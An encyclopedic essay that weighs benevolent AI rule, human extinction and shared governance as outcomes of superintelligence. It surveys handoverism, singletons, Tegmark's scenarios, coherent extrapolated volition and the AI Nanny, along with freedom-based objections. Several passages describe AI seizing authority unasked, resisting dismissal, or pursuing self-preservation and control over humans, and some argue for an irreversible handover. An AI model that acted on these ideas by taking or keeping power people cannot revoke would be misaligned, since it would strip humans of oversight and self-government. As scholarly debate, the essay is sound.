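# Benevolent AI rule, human extinction and shared governance as long-term outcomes of advanced AI

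## The three outcomes and the terms of the debate

People who build and study advanced artificial intelligence disagree about who would hold final authority over human affairs once machines outperform humans at most intellectual work, and about whether humans would survive. In her November essay *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a machine to end up ruling everyone. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other outcome once superintelligence exists, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo, not the employee, described the ruler as benevolent, and its benevolence is only a hope. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there thought the same way. One anonymous remark and a newcomer's impressions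 are enough to show that some of the people building these systems hold this view, but not how many.

The employee had two outcomes in mind. Under benevolent AI rule, an AI holds final authority over human affairs and uses it for human good. Final authority means the power to settle disagreements between humans and the AI, so an AI that runs an electricity grid does not have it if a parliament can switch the AI off. Human extinction means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that leaves survivors does not count.

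Others look for a third outcome, shared governance, in which humans keep real authority and AI has a defined part in decisions. AI might have an advisory role, in which it informs, predicts or recommends while humans decide and act. Or humans and AI might jointly look after a commons, a resource that many parties use and any of them can deplete, such as a fishery or the climate.

### Basic terms

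A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The definition in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* also includes self-improvement, but an AI could have one property without the other. In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft book chapter, Michael Bess (2018) imagines robots that surpass humans in many domains but change their own design only within narrow limits that humans oversee. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. The singularity is the supposed point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than humans can follow or predict.

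Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, intend. The difference between the two matters because an AI fully aligned with its makers will help them rule the world if that is what they want.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence or a moral code that everyone has reason to follow and enforce. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the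 whole civilisation does too, with no rival state left to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control kept internal challengers from emerging. In this debate, an arrangement is stable when no party able to end it has a lasting reason to do so, and when it recovers from shocks. A singleton removes everyone else's ability to end it, so only the ruler's own reasons matter. Shared governance leaves several parties with that ability, so it has to keep each of them from having a lasting reason to use it.

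A handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority from humans to AI, which is different from letting AI perform tasks. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that an AI can drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from end to end without running the world. The distinction is not always clear, since, as thezvi points out, anyone who uses an AI to write code already leaves some decisions to it. A workable test for a handover is whether humans can take the decision back.

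AI rule could also come about without a handover. A machine could seize authority unasked and then use it well. Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes one future, *Singularia*, in which AIs behave towards humans like benevolent gods, either through careful design or as a by-product of their human origins. Authority could also pass to AI through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone deciding on a transfer. Handoverism is the view that a handover is the best or the only realistic good outcome. The label dates from 2026, and critics use it more than adherents do. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a version of the view.

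### Two meanings of extinction before a singularity

The employee Teslo quotes seems to have feared that superintelligence would arrive and then kill everyone. Humans might also die out earlier, and "extinction before a singularity" can mean two things.

One meaning is that AI, or a conflict that AI drives, kills everyone before any runaway self-improvement begins. The AI would not have to be superintelligent. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, separates human misuse of AI, for example to create new viruses or mount cyberattacks, from loss of control, in which AI agents start to pursue goals of their own. Either might in principle kill everyone while humans were still designing each new generation of AI. The other is that humanity destroys itself in some unrelated way, such as nuclear war, before advanced AI exists.

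These possibilities support opposite policies. Building AI creates the risk that an early AI causes human extinction, which is a reason to slow down. Nuclear war could happen without advanced AI, and by Bostrom's argument about arms races, AI might reduce that danger, so anyone who thinks the danger is high has a reason to hurry. A single figure for "the probability of extinction" that combines the two risks supports neither policy. Some cases are hard to classify. If terrorists design a virus with an AI's help, the deaths count as caused by AI only if the attack would have failed without it, and that may be impossible to establish.

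### Twelve scenarios, and what the three outcomes leave out

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Ariel Conn summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Two of the futures involve "uploads", human minds that run on computers. Conn does not always specify who makes the decisions, so the last column below is partly inference.

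| Scenario | What happens | Who holds final authority |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | The AI |
| Protector god | An AI raises human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists | The AI |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone creating another | The AI on that matter, humans on most others |
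| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | The AI |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | The AI; no humans remain |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs | The AIs; no humans remain |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means before superintelligence | Nobody |
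| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology it produces, for good or ill | The humans who control it |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Spread among owners |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist with no private property and a guaranteed income | Humans, cyborgs and uploads |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research | The state |
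| Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | Humans |

Benevolent dictator and Protector god are clear cases of benevolent AI rule, and Gatekeeper is a minimal one. In Tegmark's fuller account of the dictator, the AI divides the Earth into sectors that make their own laws, but forbids everyone to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival. It abolishes disease and poverty, yet people have no say in humanity's overall direction. Protector god raises a further worry, because its hidden AI dominates people who have never noticed it. In political philosophy, domination means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does.

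Three more scenarios end in extinction: Conquerors, Descendants and Self-destruction. Of the other six, Zookeeper is AI rule without benevolence, where humans survive but could be miserable. In 1984 and Reversion, nobody builds a superintelligence, and thezvi thinks every alternative to handover except not building one is at least as doomed as handover itself. The remaining scenarios leave humans with some kind of authority, but in none of the twelve do humans and a superintelligence govern together through a common institution. Libertarian utopia comes closest, though its parties respect one another's property more than they make decisions together.

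### Bess's six questions

Tegmark presents his futures as parallel alternatives, while Bess derives his from a series of questions, each depending on the answer before it. Bess first asks whether a superintelligent machine is possible and whether humans will build one. He then asks whether the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, will be hard (swift and self-accelerating) or soft (slow, with machines that stay stable). If it is soft, he asks whether a global hegemon will emerge. If one does, the next question is whether it will be malevolent or benevolent. If none does, it is how humans will relate to the new machines.

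Bess ends the analysis of the hard branch early. Humans would probably be at the machine's mercy and could not know beforehand what it would do. It might turn out malicious or kind, or might ignore people much as people ignore the bacteria in their gut. AI rule in the full sense, good or bad, belongs on this branch.

The hegemon on the soft branch is the group of people who hold a monopoly on obedient machines, not an AI. Bess thinks everything depends on their character and ideology. He argues that they need not become tyrants, citing the United States, which did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to conquer the world, and Mikhail Gorbachev's circle, which gave up its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union and its control of Eastern Europe. Both are real cases of restraint, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. By Bess's own account, the Soviet leaders also believed their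 empire faced economic and technological decline, a pressure that owners of the world's only advanced AI would be unlikely to feel.

Bess illustrates the branches with fiction. In a story set in 2114, a ruling party with a monopoly on military force has nearly ended poverty and lets its critics organise, but it holds no real elections. In another, set in 2119, no single power dominates, and the United Nations holds the machines in trust for all humankind. National delegations hear and debate the machines' proposals, and usually decide to follow them. The narrator, a UN investigator, admits that the arrangement sometimes feels like a dictatorship.

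Formally, that second world has shared governance with an advisory AI. Human authority there is real only if the delegates still understand enough to have grounds for refusing a proposal, and if their refusal would hold.

### Who rules, and for whose benefit

Misaki Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* offers a more compact classification. The paper comes from a January 2026 workshop on emergent machine ethics, the study of norms that may arise among AI systems without a designer imposing them. Inoue takes two questions from Aristotle's *Politics*, how many rule and for whose benefit, and applies them to three scenarios.

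| Scenario | Rule for the common good | Rule for the rulers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton: one AI, or the organisation that controls it, monopolises overwhelming intelligence | Philosopher king or monarchy | Tyranny, or a threat to human existence |
| Multipolar: a few states or companies compete, each with its own advanced AI | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem: many AIs, people and organisations depend on one another | Polity, Aristotle's name for good rule by the many | Mob rule |

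Benevolent AI rule corresponds to the philosopher king, and shared governance corresponds to the polity, which is not on Tegmark's list. Inoue thinks the ecosystem scenario is the most desirable and promising of the three. The argument for it rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that advanced AIs will pursue certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. If the network's collapse would threaten those final goals, the AIs have a reason to keep it going.

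The weak point of Inoue's scenario is that it assumes mutual dependence from the start. If AIs depended on one another but no longer on humans, they would have the same reason to preserve the network but no reason to keep humans in it. Inoue also uses instrumental convergence to predict that AIs will try to control humans, because humans are a source of uncertainty. Whether the incentive to keep humans in the network is stronger than the incentive to control them depends on how much AIs still need humans.

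The grid also leaves out worlds without superintelligence. Its tyranny cell includes both rulers who oppress humans and rulers who kill them. Tegmark treats these as separate scenarios, Zookeeper and Conquerors.

Rule by a few humans through an obedient AI appears in all three schemes. It is Bess's hegemon, and it is Tegmark's Enslaved god when only a few people control the AI. In Inoue's grid it is a singleton, because an organisation that controls the dominant AI counts as one ruler. Counting the people in charge instead would make it an aristocracy or oligarchy. Inoue places a singleton in the good column when alignment succeeds, but that follows only if alignment means serving people generally. An AI that obeys a selfish group belongs under tyranny, so the choice of column depends on what the people in control want.

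If a small group ruled through an obedient AI, most people might have no more say than they would under AI rule. A loose definition of shared governance would include this arrangement, since humans keep real authority and AI has a defined part. The term therefore has to mean authority that people hold broadly, either directly or through representatives they can remove.

### The dispute of late 2026

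The risk of extinction became publicly disputed in autumn 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A dispute over handing decisions to AI followed on 25 November. Axios reported that day that some Anthropic employees believed humanity might eventually need to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems, an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and rival executives rejected, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

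Four questions divide the positions:

1. How do the outcomes compare in value, and is life under an AI ruler so much better than extinction that people should accept it to escape the risk?
2. Can anyone verify that an AI is benevolent before it holds power, and would its benevolence last?
3. Would an AI far stronger than its human partners keep an agreement with them once it could do without them?
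4. Would human authority survive competition between states and companies that each stand to gain by leaving more decisions to machines?

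## The case for rule by a benevolent AI

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander uses the word handoverism for the view that human interests come first and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them well. He finds this view plausible. He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AIs should take over and either kill humans or override their interests, and he considers successionism very bad. Four arguments support AI rule in the handoverist sense, based on coordination, competence, service and inevitability. They have different premises and do not all support the same kind of ruler.

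### Coordination

Some disasters happen even though nobody wants them. Suppose two rival powers each choose whether to build a dangerous weapon. Each values mutual restraint at 3, an arms race at 1, a monopoly on the weapon at 4, and facing an armed rival unarmed at 0. Whatever its rival does, each power does better by arming (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Now suppose an authority penalizes any power that arms by 2. Arming then yields 2 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and −1 instead of 0 against an armed one, so both hold back. This works only if the authority is a singleton, meaning an authority that no one can defy.

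Bostrom's case for a singleton, applied to AI, runs as follows:

1. Some global coordination problems may be unsolvable while several independent powers exist at the top level.
2. These problems could cause enormous destruction or even extinction.
3. A singleton could solve them.
4. A benevolent superintelligence could be a singleton.
5. Therefore there is a strong reason to want a benevolent superintelligence at the top.

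Besides arms races, Bostrom's list of problems includes a wasteful race to colonise space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, rival colonists with no singleton to restrain them burn up the resources of the cosmos as they compete to claim them. Bostrom also worries that a single state or group might gain a decisive technological lead and take most of the world's wealth, which a singleton set up beforehand might have distributed more fairly. Finally, competition could favour traits that make life worse for everyone who has them, and a singleton could change which traits bring success.

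Bostrom also answers the fear that a singleton would resemble a huge bureaucracy. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, because the League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war, yet neither could overrule a great power.

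The argument assumes that independent powers cannot solve these problems by themselves, but they have solved some. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without a world government. The argument is therefore strongest for problems where cheating is easy to hide or where a single cheater could win everything.

It also gives no reason to prefer an AI to people, since a democratic world republic would satisfy the third premise equally well. Anyone who wants an AI to rule has to explain why humans should not rule instead, and the competence argument is one attempt at this.

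### Competence

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. He wanted guardians to rule instead, chosen for their ability and educated for decades. The same reasoning can favour a machine:

1. Governing well takes knowledge, judgement and honesty.
2. An advanced AI could have more of each than any human ruler.
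3. Whoever would govern best should govern.
4. Therefore an advanced AI should govern.

Alexander presents the argument through an imagined American election in 2028. The candidates are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's AI model. Claude 10 cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. It is smarter than its opponents and consults wiser people on the few subjects where it is weak. Its policy opinions are also closer to the reader's than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it.

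He expects readers to suspect a hidden flaw, and he replies that machines need not share human failings. People may be crooked timber, he writes, but a woodworking machine can cut a perfect right angle. The comparison supports his case less than he wants, because people agree on what a right angle is and can check one with a set square, but they have no comparable agreement about what makes a tax system just.

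That difference is the main objection to the competence argument. Two people can agree on how many lives a lockdown would save and how many businesses it would ruin, and still disagree about whether to impose it. More knowledge corrects factual mistakes, but it does not determine how many lost livelihoods are acceptable to save a life. The third premise assumes that people share a standard for what counts as governing best, but they do not share one when their values conflict.

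A defender can reply that human governments face the same conflicts and have to settle them too. An AI that understood both sides might find compromises that human negotiators miss. Many political failures also come more from ignorance or corruption than from conflicts of value, and an AI could have a clear advantage there. Alexander thinks the quality of politics matters a great deal, because fifty more years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. His Claude 10 also has well-considered views on when to follow its conscience and when to defer to the public.

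The reply shows that conflicts of value do not disqualify an AI in particular, but not that an AI should settle them, because greater intelligence gives nobody a stronger claim to choose between other people's values. Alexander avoids this difficulty in his ballot by stipulating that Claude 10 agrees with the reader more than its rivals do. That could be true for many voters but not all. A voter who agrees with Ocasio-Cortez about everything would be closer to her, and for that voter Claude 10 would be a capable opponent. If it won, its authority over her supporters would come from the election, not its intelligence.

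thezvi quotes Amodei on a related point. Advocates of autocracy, Amodei says, have claimed since the Greek and Roman philosophers that it produces better decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, and says he would refuse to give up self-determination even if it were true.

### Service

Alexander thinks that the idea of an AI ruler repels people mainly because of a nationalist picture of the state. On that picture, the state expresses the life of a people, so its leader ought to be one of them. He prefers a liberal picture, from which he builds a different argument:

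1. The state exists to help individuals fulfil their own goals, by supplying services such as coordination, public order and redistribution.
2. When machines can supply a service better than people can, it is fine to automate it.
3. AI could supply the services of the state better than human officials do.
4. Therefore it is fine to automate government, including legislators and presidents.

Alexander uses rubbish collection as an example. If robots did it more safely and cleanly than people, a city would eventually switch to robots, and few residents would feel that they had lost their dignity. Politicians call the president a public servant, and Alexander sees no reason for robots to take over other public servants' jobs but not the president's.

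The argument depends on a strict reading of its first premise, that people value the state only for what it delivers. Alexander admits that he may be taking away more of the state's sacredness than he means to. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will reject the premise.

Even if the service argument is accepted, it supports a permanent AI ruler much more weakly than an AI that people can dismiss, however good the ruler's service has been. A city that employs robot rubbish collectors decides what counts as rubbish and can cancel the contract. A government, however, makes the rules under which every other service operates, including the rules for removing the government. Once an AI controls those rules and nobody can remove it, the public no longer has a customer's power to set the terms or end the service.

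Alexander could answer that sensible people sometimes give up control to an expert, as a patient does under anaesthetic, although the patient has agreed to a particular operation and expects to regain control after waking.

### Inevitability

The laboratory employee whom Teslo quotes expected AI rule partly because he thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

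1. Someone will build superintelligence, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Once it exists, humans cannot keep final authority.
3. If an AI holds final authority, humans survive only if it is benevolent.
4. Therefore humanity's only hope of survival is a benevolent AI ruler.

The second premise is supported by thezvi, who dismisses plans for keeping superintelligence under human control as either unstable or worse than a handover. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, but that the companies have nothing better to offer. In his view, they talk about democracy and hope that humans and wiser AIs will eventually find a solution.

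The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees and believes humans should keep control. He wants them to use AI to monitor AI while aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. thezvi admires the proposal but objects that it would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one. This objection shows that the plan is incomplete, but not that no such plan could work.

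The argument depends most on its first premise, on which thezvi and the employee disagree. Thezvi treats not building superintelligence as a real option, so he sees the prospect of AI rule as a reason to stop. The evidence that nobody can stop is mostly testimony from people in the industry. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argues that organisations end up speeding up the machine future and giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do. Teslo told a New York Times reporter that some people in San Francisco feel unable to stop by themselves and want an outside force to stop them.

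Teslo's observation counts against the first premise as much as for it. A company may be unable to stop alone because its rivals would continue, but a government could stop all the companies it regulates at once, and several governments could agree to do the same. Governments might choose not to. Teslo also cautions that people who work close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

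Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that benevolent AI rule is the least bad outcome still available. A person could accept the argument and still want to postpone AI rule for as long as possible. The argument also doesn't cover what a benevolent AI would do with its authority.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute now called MIRI, tried to give such an account in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want. If programmers wrote their own moral views into it instead, he argued, everyone would have to live with the programmers' mistakes.

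He explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, believes it is in box A and asks for box A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B and wants to give Fred what he is really after will hand him box B. Yudkowsky used the word volition for what Fred wants in this second sense. Applied to everyone, the procedure has several steps:

1. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had developed further together.
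2. It estimates how reliable the predictions are. A prediction is less reliable if it could easily have come out differently, if a person's wishes contradict one another, or if the result is so remote that the person today could hardly understand it.
3. It looks for places where different people's extrapolated wishes converge.
4. It acts where they converge and holds back where they conflict. Preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen.

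Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could later replace. The result might be an active ruler, a minimal guardian or no AI ruler at all. Supporters of the competence argument can use the proposal to address conflicts of value, but it assumes that people's wishes grow more alike as they know and understand more.

People might not agree about predation, for example. Suppose a superintelligence could redesign nature so that no animal ever ate another alive. Some people think that the suffering of prey is a great evil and that anyone who could end it should. Others think that wild nature has a value of its own, which the redesign would destroy. Both groups could know exactly how much the animals suffer, reason without error and still disagree, because they weigh suffering and wildness differently.

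Yudkowsky's procedure would then have the AI leave nature alone, which gives one group everything it wants and the other nothing. The AI could look for agreement on how to settle the dispute, for example by a vote or by dividing the Earth into wild and redesigned regions. A division would not satisfy people who think suffering is equally bad everywhere. A vote would help only if the losers' extrapolated selves accepted the result.

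The programmers must also decide how much agreement counts as convergence and whose wishes the AI will consult. Yudkowsky proposed consulting humankind. If the AI also consulted the prey, it might reach the opposite result. The AI could later change these rules to follow the extrapolated wishes, but the programmers' first choice determines how much agreement a change requires.

The procedure would still be useful. Almost everyone would presumably want the AI to prevent human extinction and cure painful diseases, and it could act on those wishes while leaving predation alone. But the more often people's wishes diverge, the less the AI would do, and the less it could offer people who expect a ruler to settle their disputes.

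People also disagree about whether such an AI would have humanity's consent. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira argues with Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US. Elmore thinks that Yudkowsky did not properly account for humanity's consent, while Shapira thinks that the procedure already includes it. They may have different kinds of consent in mind, since the procedure tests whether people would agree if they were wiser and better informed, not whether they agree now, before anyone switches on the AI.

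### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited artificial general intelligence (an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks). It would keep the planet under control while humans worked out what kind of singularity they wanted and how to build it, so it could rule without a final answer about what humanity wants.

Goertzel's paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) starts from a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thought that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs will have lost the motivation to bring one about. Goertzel describes one such scenario, in which people build a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers to delay the singularity or prevent it permanently.

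According to an article on the Alignment Forum, the Nanny would be somewhat smarter than humans, connect to a global surveillance network and control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *nanny ai* adds that it could reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it. It would prevent any technological development that might hinder it and hand control to another AI at a set time.

The limits are less reassuring than they appear. The end of the Nanny's term would not return final authority to humans, because its successor is another AI. That successor is also a technology that could threaten the Nanny's control, so the designers would have to write an exception into the Nanny's orders and rely on the Nanny to honour it. In the version that prevents the singularity for good, the Nanny's term never ends.

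The proposal depends on people being able to build a safe Nanny sooner than a safe superintelligence. In a paper cited on GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems in building a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that is reliably good for humanity. If so, building a Nanny first would save little time.

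Goertzel could best reply that keeping the peace requires a less complete account of human values than running the world does. That is plausible, but the Nanny would still have to recognise serious threats, respect the limits on its own power and accept being replaced, and each of these is an alignment problem. Goertzel concedes that the Nanny would be risky, but argues that it may be a necessary evil, better than letting dangerous technologies develop unchecked.

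A simpler design would use specialised software, rather than a generally intelligent AI, to detect forbidden AI projects. The people who ran the software would hold final authority, so this would be a human surveillance state, not AI rule.

### Alexander's versions of handover

Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest. He calls the weakest "Kemalist AI", apparently a reference to Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded.

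The argument for rule by a benevolent AI begins with why democracies survive. A would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight, and in a democracy both groups can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. Someone would then have to give orders to an army of machines, and Alexander sees a problem with each arrangement. A president with sole command could stage a coup at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve each order, they could rule together as an oligarchy. Each order could instead require approval from 51% of voters, given with private digital keys, but he doubts that anyone would put this into practice.

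His solution is to align the AIs with democracy itself rather than with any person or group. He counts this as a handover because the government would ultimately rest on what the AIs value. He thinks it differs from today's reliance on human soldiers mainly in being more final.

This gives a reason to prefer an AI to people, which Bostrom's argument lacks. A human singleton with an AI army would be only as safe as the few people who command it. But Alexander argues by ruling out alternatives, and he admits that complicated ones are imaginable. For instance, command could be divided among many more people or among separate forces. His conclusion follows only if such schemes are harder to achieve than machines that stay loyal to democracy.

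The army in this version would govern nothing in ordinary times. But if two candidates both claimed to have won an election and the courts disagreed about who had won, the machines would have to decide whose orders were lawful, and no human force could overrule them. Loyalty to democracy would not settle the question, because each candidate would claim to be defending democracy.

Alexander's next version, President Claude, turns the imagined election of 2028 into a proposal. He argues that even if the army is loyal, unscrupulous politicians could win elections with AI-made propaganda, divide the resources of the reachable universe among their friends and keep everyone else quiet with food and entertainment. People might then prefer to let honest AIs govern directly. The smallest change that would allow this is a constitutional amendment letting an AI run for president. This version fits the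 service argument well because voters could remove the AI, and so keep final authority, as long as elections continued and the army respected their results.

In the third version, Parliament of Angels, every citizen has an AI representative. A citizen might train it by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and listing the few points on which they disagree with that commentator. The AI would then vote as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AIs. The citizen could override it and vote directly.

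Alexander proposes AI representatives as a remedy for the faults of both representative and direct democracy. Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch. Voters who decide for themselves may lack the time to study complex laws, but an AI representative could read every clause. In California, he writes, interest groups try to exploit this lack of time by hiding large subsidies for themselves in ballot proposals with attractive titles.

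The parliament resembles coherent extrapolated volition, since both rely on what people would want if they knew more. But the AIs in the parliament bargain and vote, so they can reach a decision even when people's wishes do not converge. In the predation case, opponents of the redesign might accept it in one region in return for permanent protection of another. Defenders of prey might take that deal as the best available, even if they thought the remaining suffering was wrong. Because citizens can override their AIs, the arrangement is closer to shared governance than to AI rule, as long as enough citizens follow the negotiations to know when to step in.

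The strongest version of the proposal is called "God". According to Teslo, Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. They would simply ask it to arrange everything "as you see fit". Teslo tentatively thinks this is the version he favours. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, similarly describes the proposal as advice for a world with an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence.

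Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report about an old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that similarly described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is poor evidence of company policy. According to thezvi, it dates from 2023, Amodei did not write it, and it probably never received full corporate approval.

The case for "God" is that detailed instructions would only stop a fully aligned superintelligence from doing better than its instructors could imagine. This argument depends on the AI being fully aligned, which raises two problems. First, people would have to confirm the AI's benevolence before giving it power that they could not take back. Second, even if they could confirm it perfectly, an AI cannot carry out everyone's wishes where people's values conflict, so "fully aligned" has to mean aligned with some particular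 way of weighing those values. Under "God", the AI would choose that weighing itself, whereas the designers would have to choose it in advance with coherent extrapolated volition, and the citizens' AIs would negotiate it in the parliament.

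## The case against AI rule, even if it is benevolent

Critics object to AI rule even if the AI is benevolent and competent and everybody knows it. Some think that people under it would be unfree, some that it would have no right to govern, and others that humans would no longer direct their own lives and history. These objections don't depend on the AI making mistakes, so they would still apply to a more capable AI.

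### Freedom under a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree without suffering any interference. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never gives an unwelcome order. In Pettit's view, the slave is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill. He concludes that freedom is non-domination. On his definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects.

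Interference without domination is also possible. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his sailors to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens sing. The sailors restrain him but do not dominate him, because they are following his instructions. Pettit thinks that laws can likewise restrain citizens without dominating them, if the citizens control the lawmakers.

Robert Sparrow applied this account to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He begins with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that if humans are lucky, machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow's argument has four steps:

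1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests.
2. A superintelligent AI would have that power over everyone.
3. Making the AI friendly changes how it uses the power, but does not take the power away.
4. Therefore people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Elon Musk recently made a comparison like Minsky's, repeating his view that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to NDTV Profit. A Labrador can have an excellent life, so Sparrow's objection must be about its status, not its welfare.

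The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account. They think another party's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that the party is likely to use it. In their view, the slave is unfree because the master might change his mind or sell him, and if there were no chance of that, the slave would have lost much less freedom. Pettit answers that a slave cannot become free by flattering the master into leaving him alone.

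Pettit's answer is weaker when the master is an AI, because flattery would not work on it. If everyone knew that the AI was benevolent, they would also have no need to watch its moods or hide their opinions. Much of what degrades a slave would be absent, and the remaining wrong would be the inequality of status itself. People differ widely in how much they care about that inequality.

A defender of AI rule could also deny that an aligned AI's power is arbitrary. If its design makes it incapable of disregarding human interests, it is forced to respect them, and so it may dominate nobody under the 1997 definition. Pettit's later definition, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), avoids this objection because it describes domination as power that the people subject to it do not control. The AI dominates people in this sense because they cannot change the goals that its makers gave it. The later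 definition also fits the original example better, since a slave would still be a slave if a drug made his master permanently kind.

The best reply to Sparrow is that a ruler does not dominate people who can dismiss it. An AI president that obeyed the courts and left office after losing an election would have no more power over citizens than a human president has. This reply succeeds, but it defends something weaker than AI rule, because voters keep final authority. It applies to Alexander's President Claude but not to his "God", whom people cannot dismiss. Even President Claude's voters would depend on its goodwill if it commanded every soldier and would leave only because it chose to, just as a slave depends on the goodwill of a master who has promised freedom on request.

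### Expertise and the right to rule

The competence argument for AI rule assumes that whoever would govern best should govern. David Estlund challenges this assumption in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He divides the case for rule by the knowledgeable into three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. A few people know those answers better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge gives them a right to rule.

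Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to control his diet. In Estlund's view, political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably reject almost any proposed group of experts. For example, they might suspect that the experts share an unnoticed bias. If people knew that an AI was benevolent, they would not have that suspicion, but they could still disagree about how it should weigh conflicting values and reasonably reject its authority on that ground.

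Estlund still thinks competence matters. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, since otherwise a coin toss would be just as fair. Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He agrees that expertise gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions on serious matters. For example, a defendant may object to a jury that ignored the evidence, even if no wiser jury was available. A defender of AI rule could say that if human electorates are incompetent, they have no right to govern one another, and the AI may take their place.

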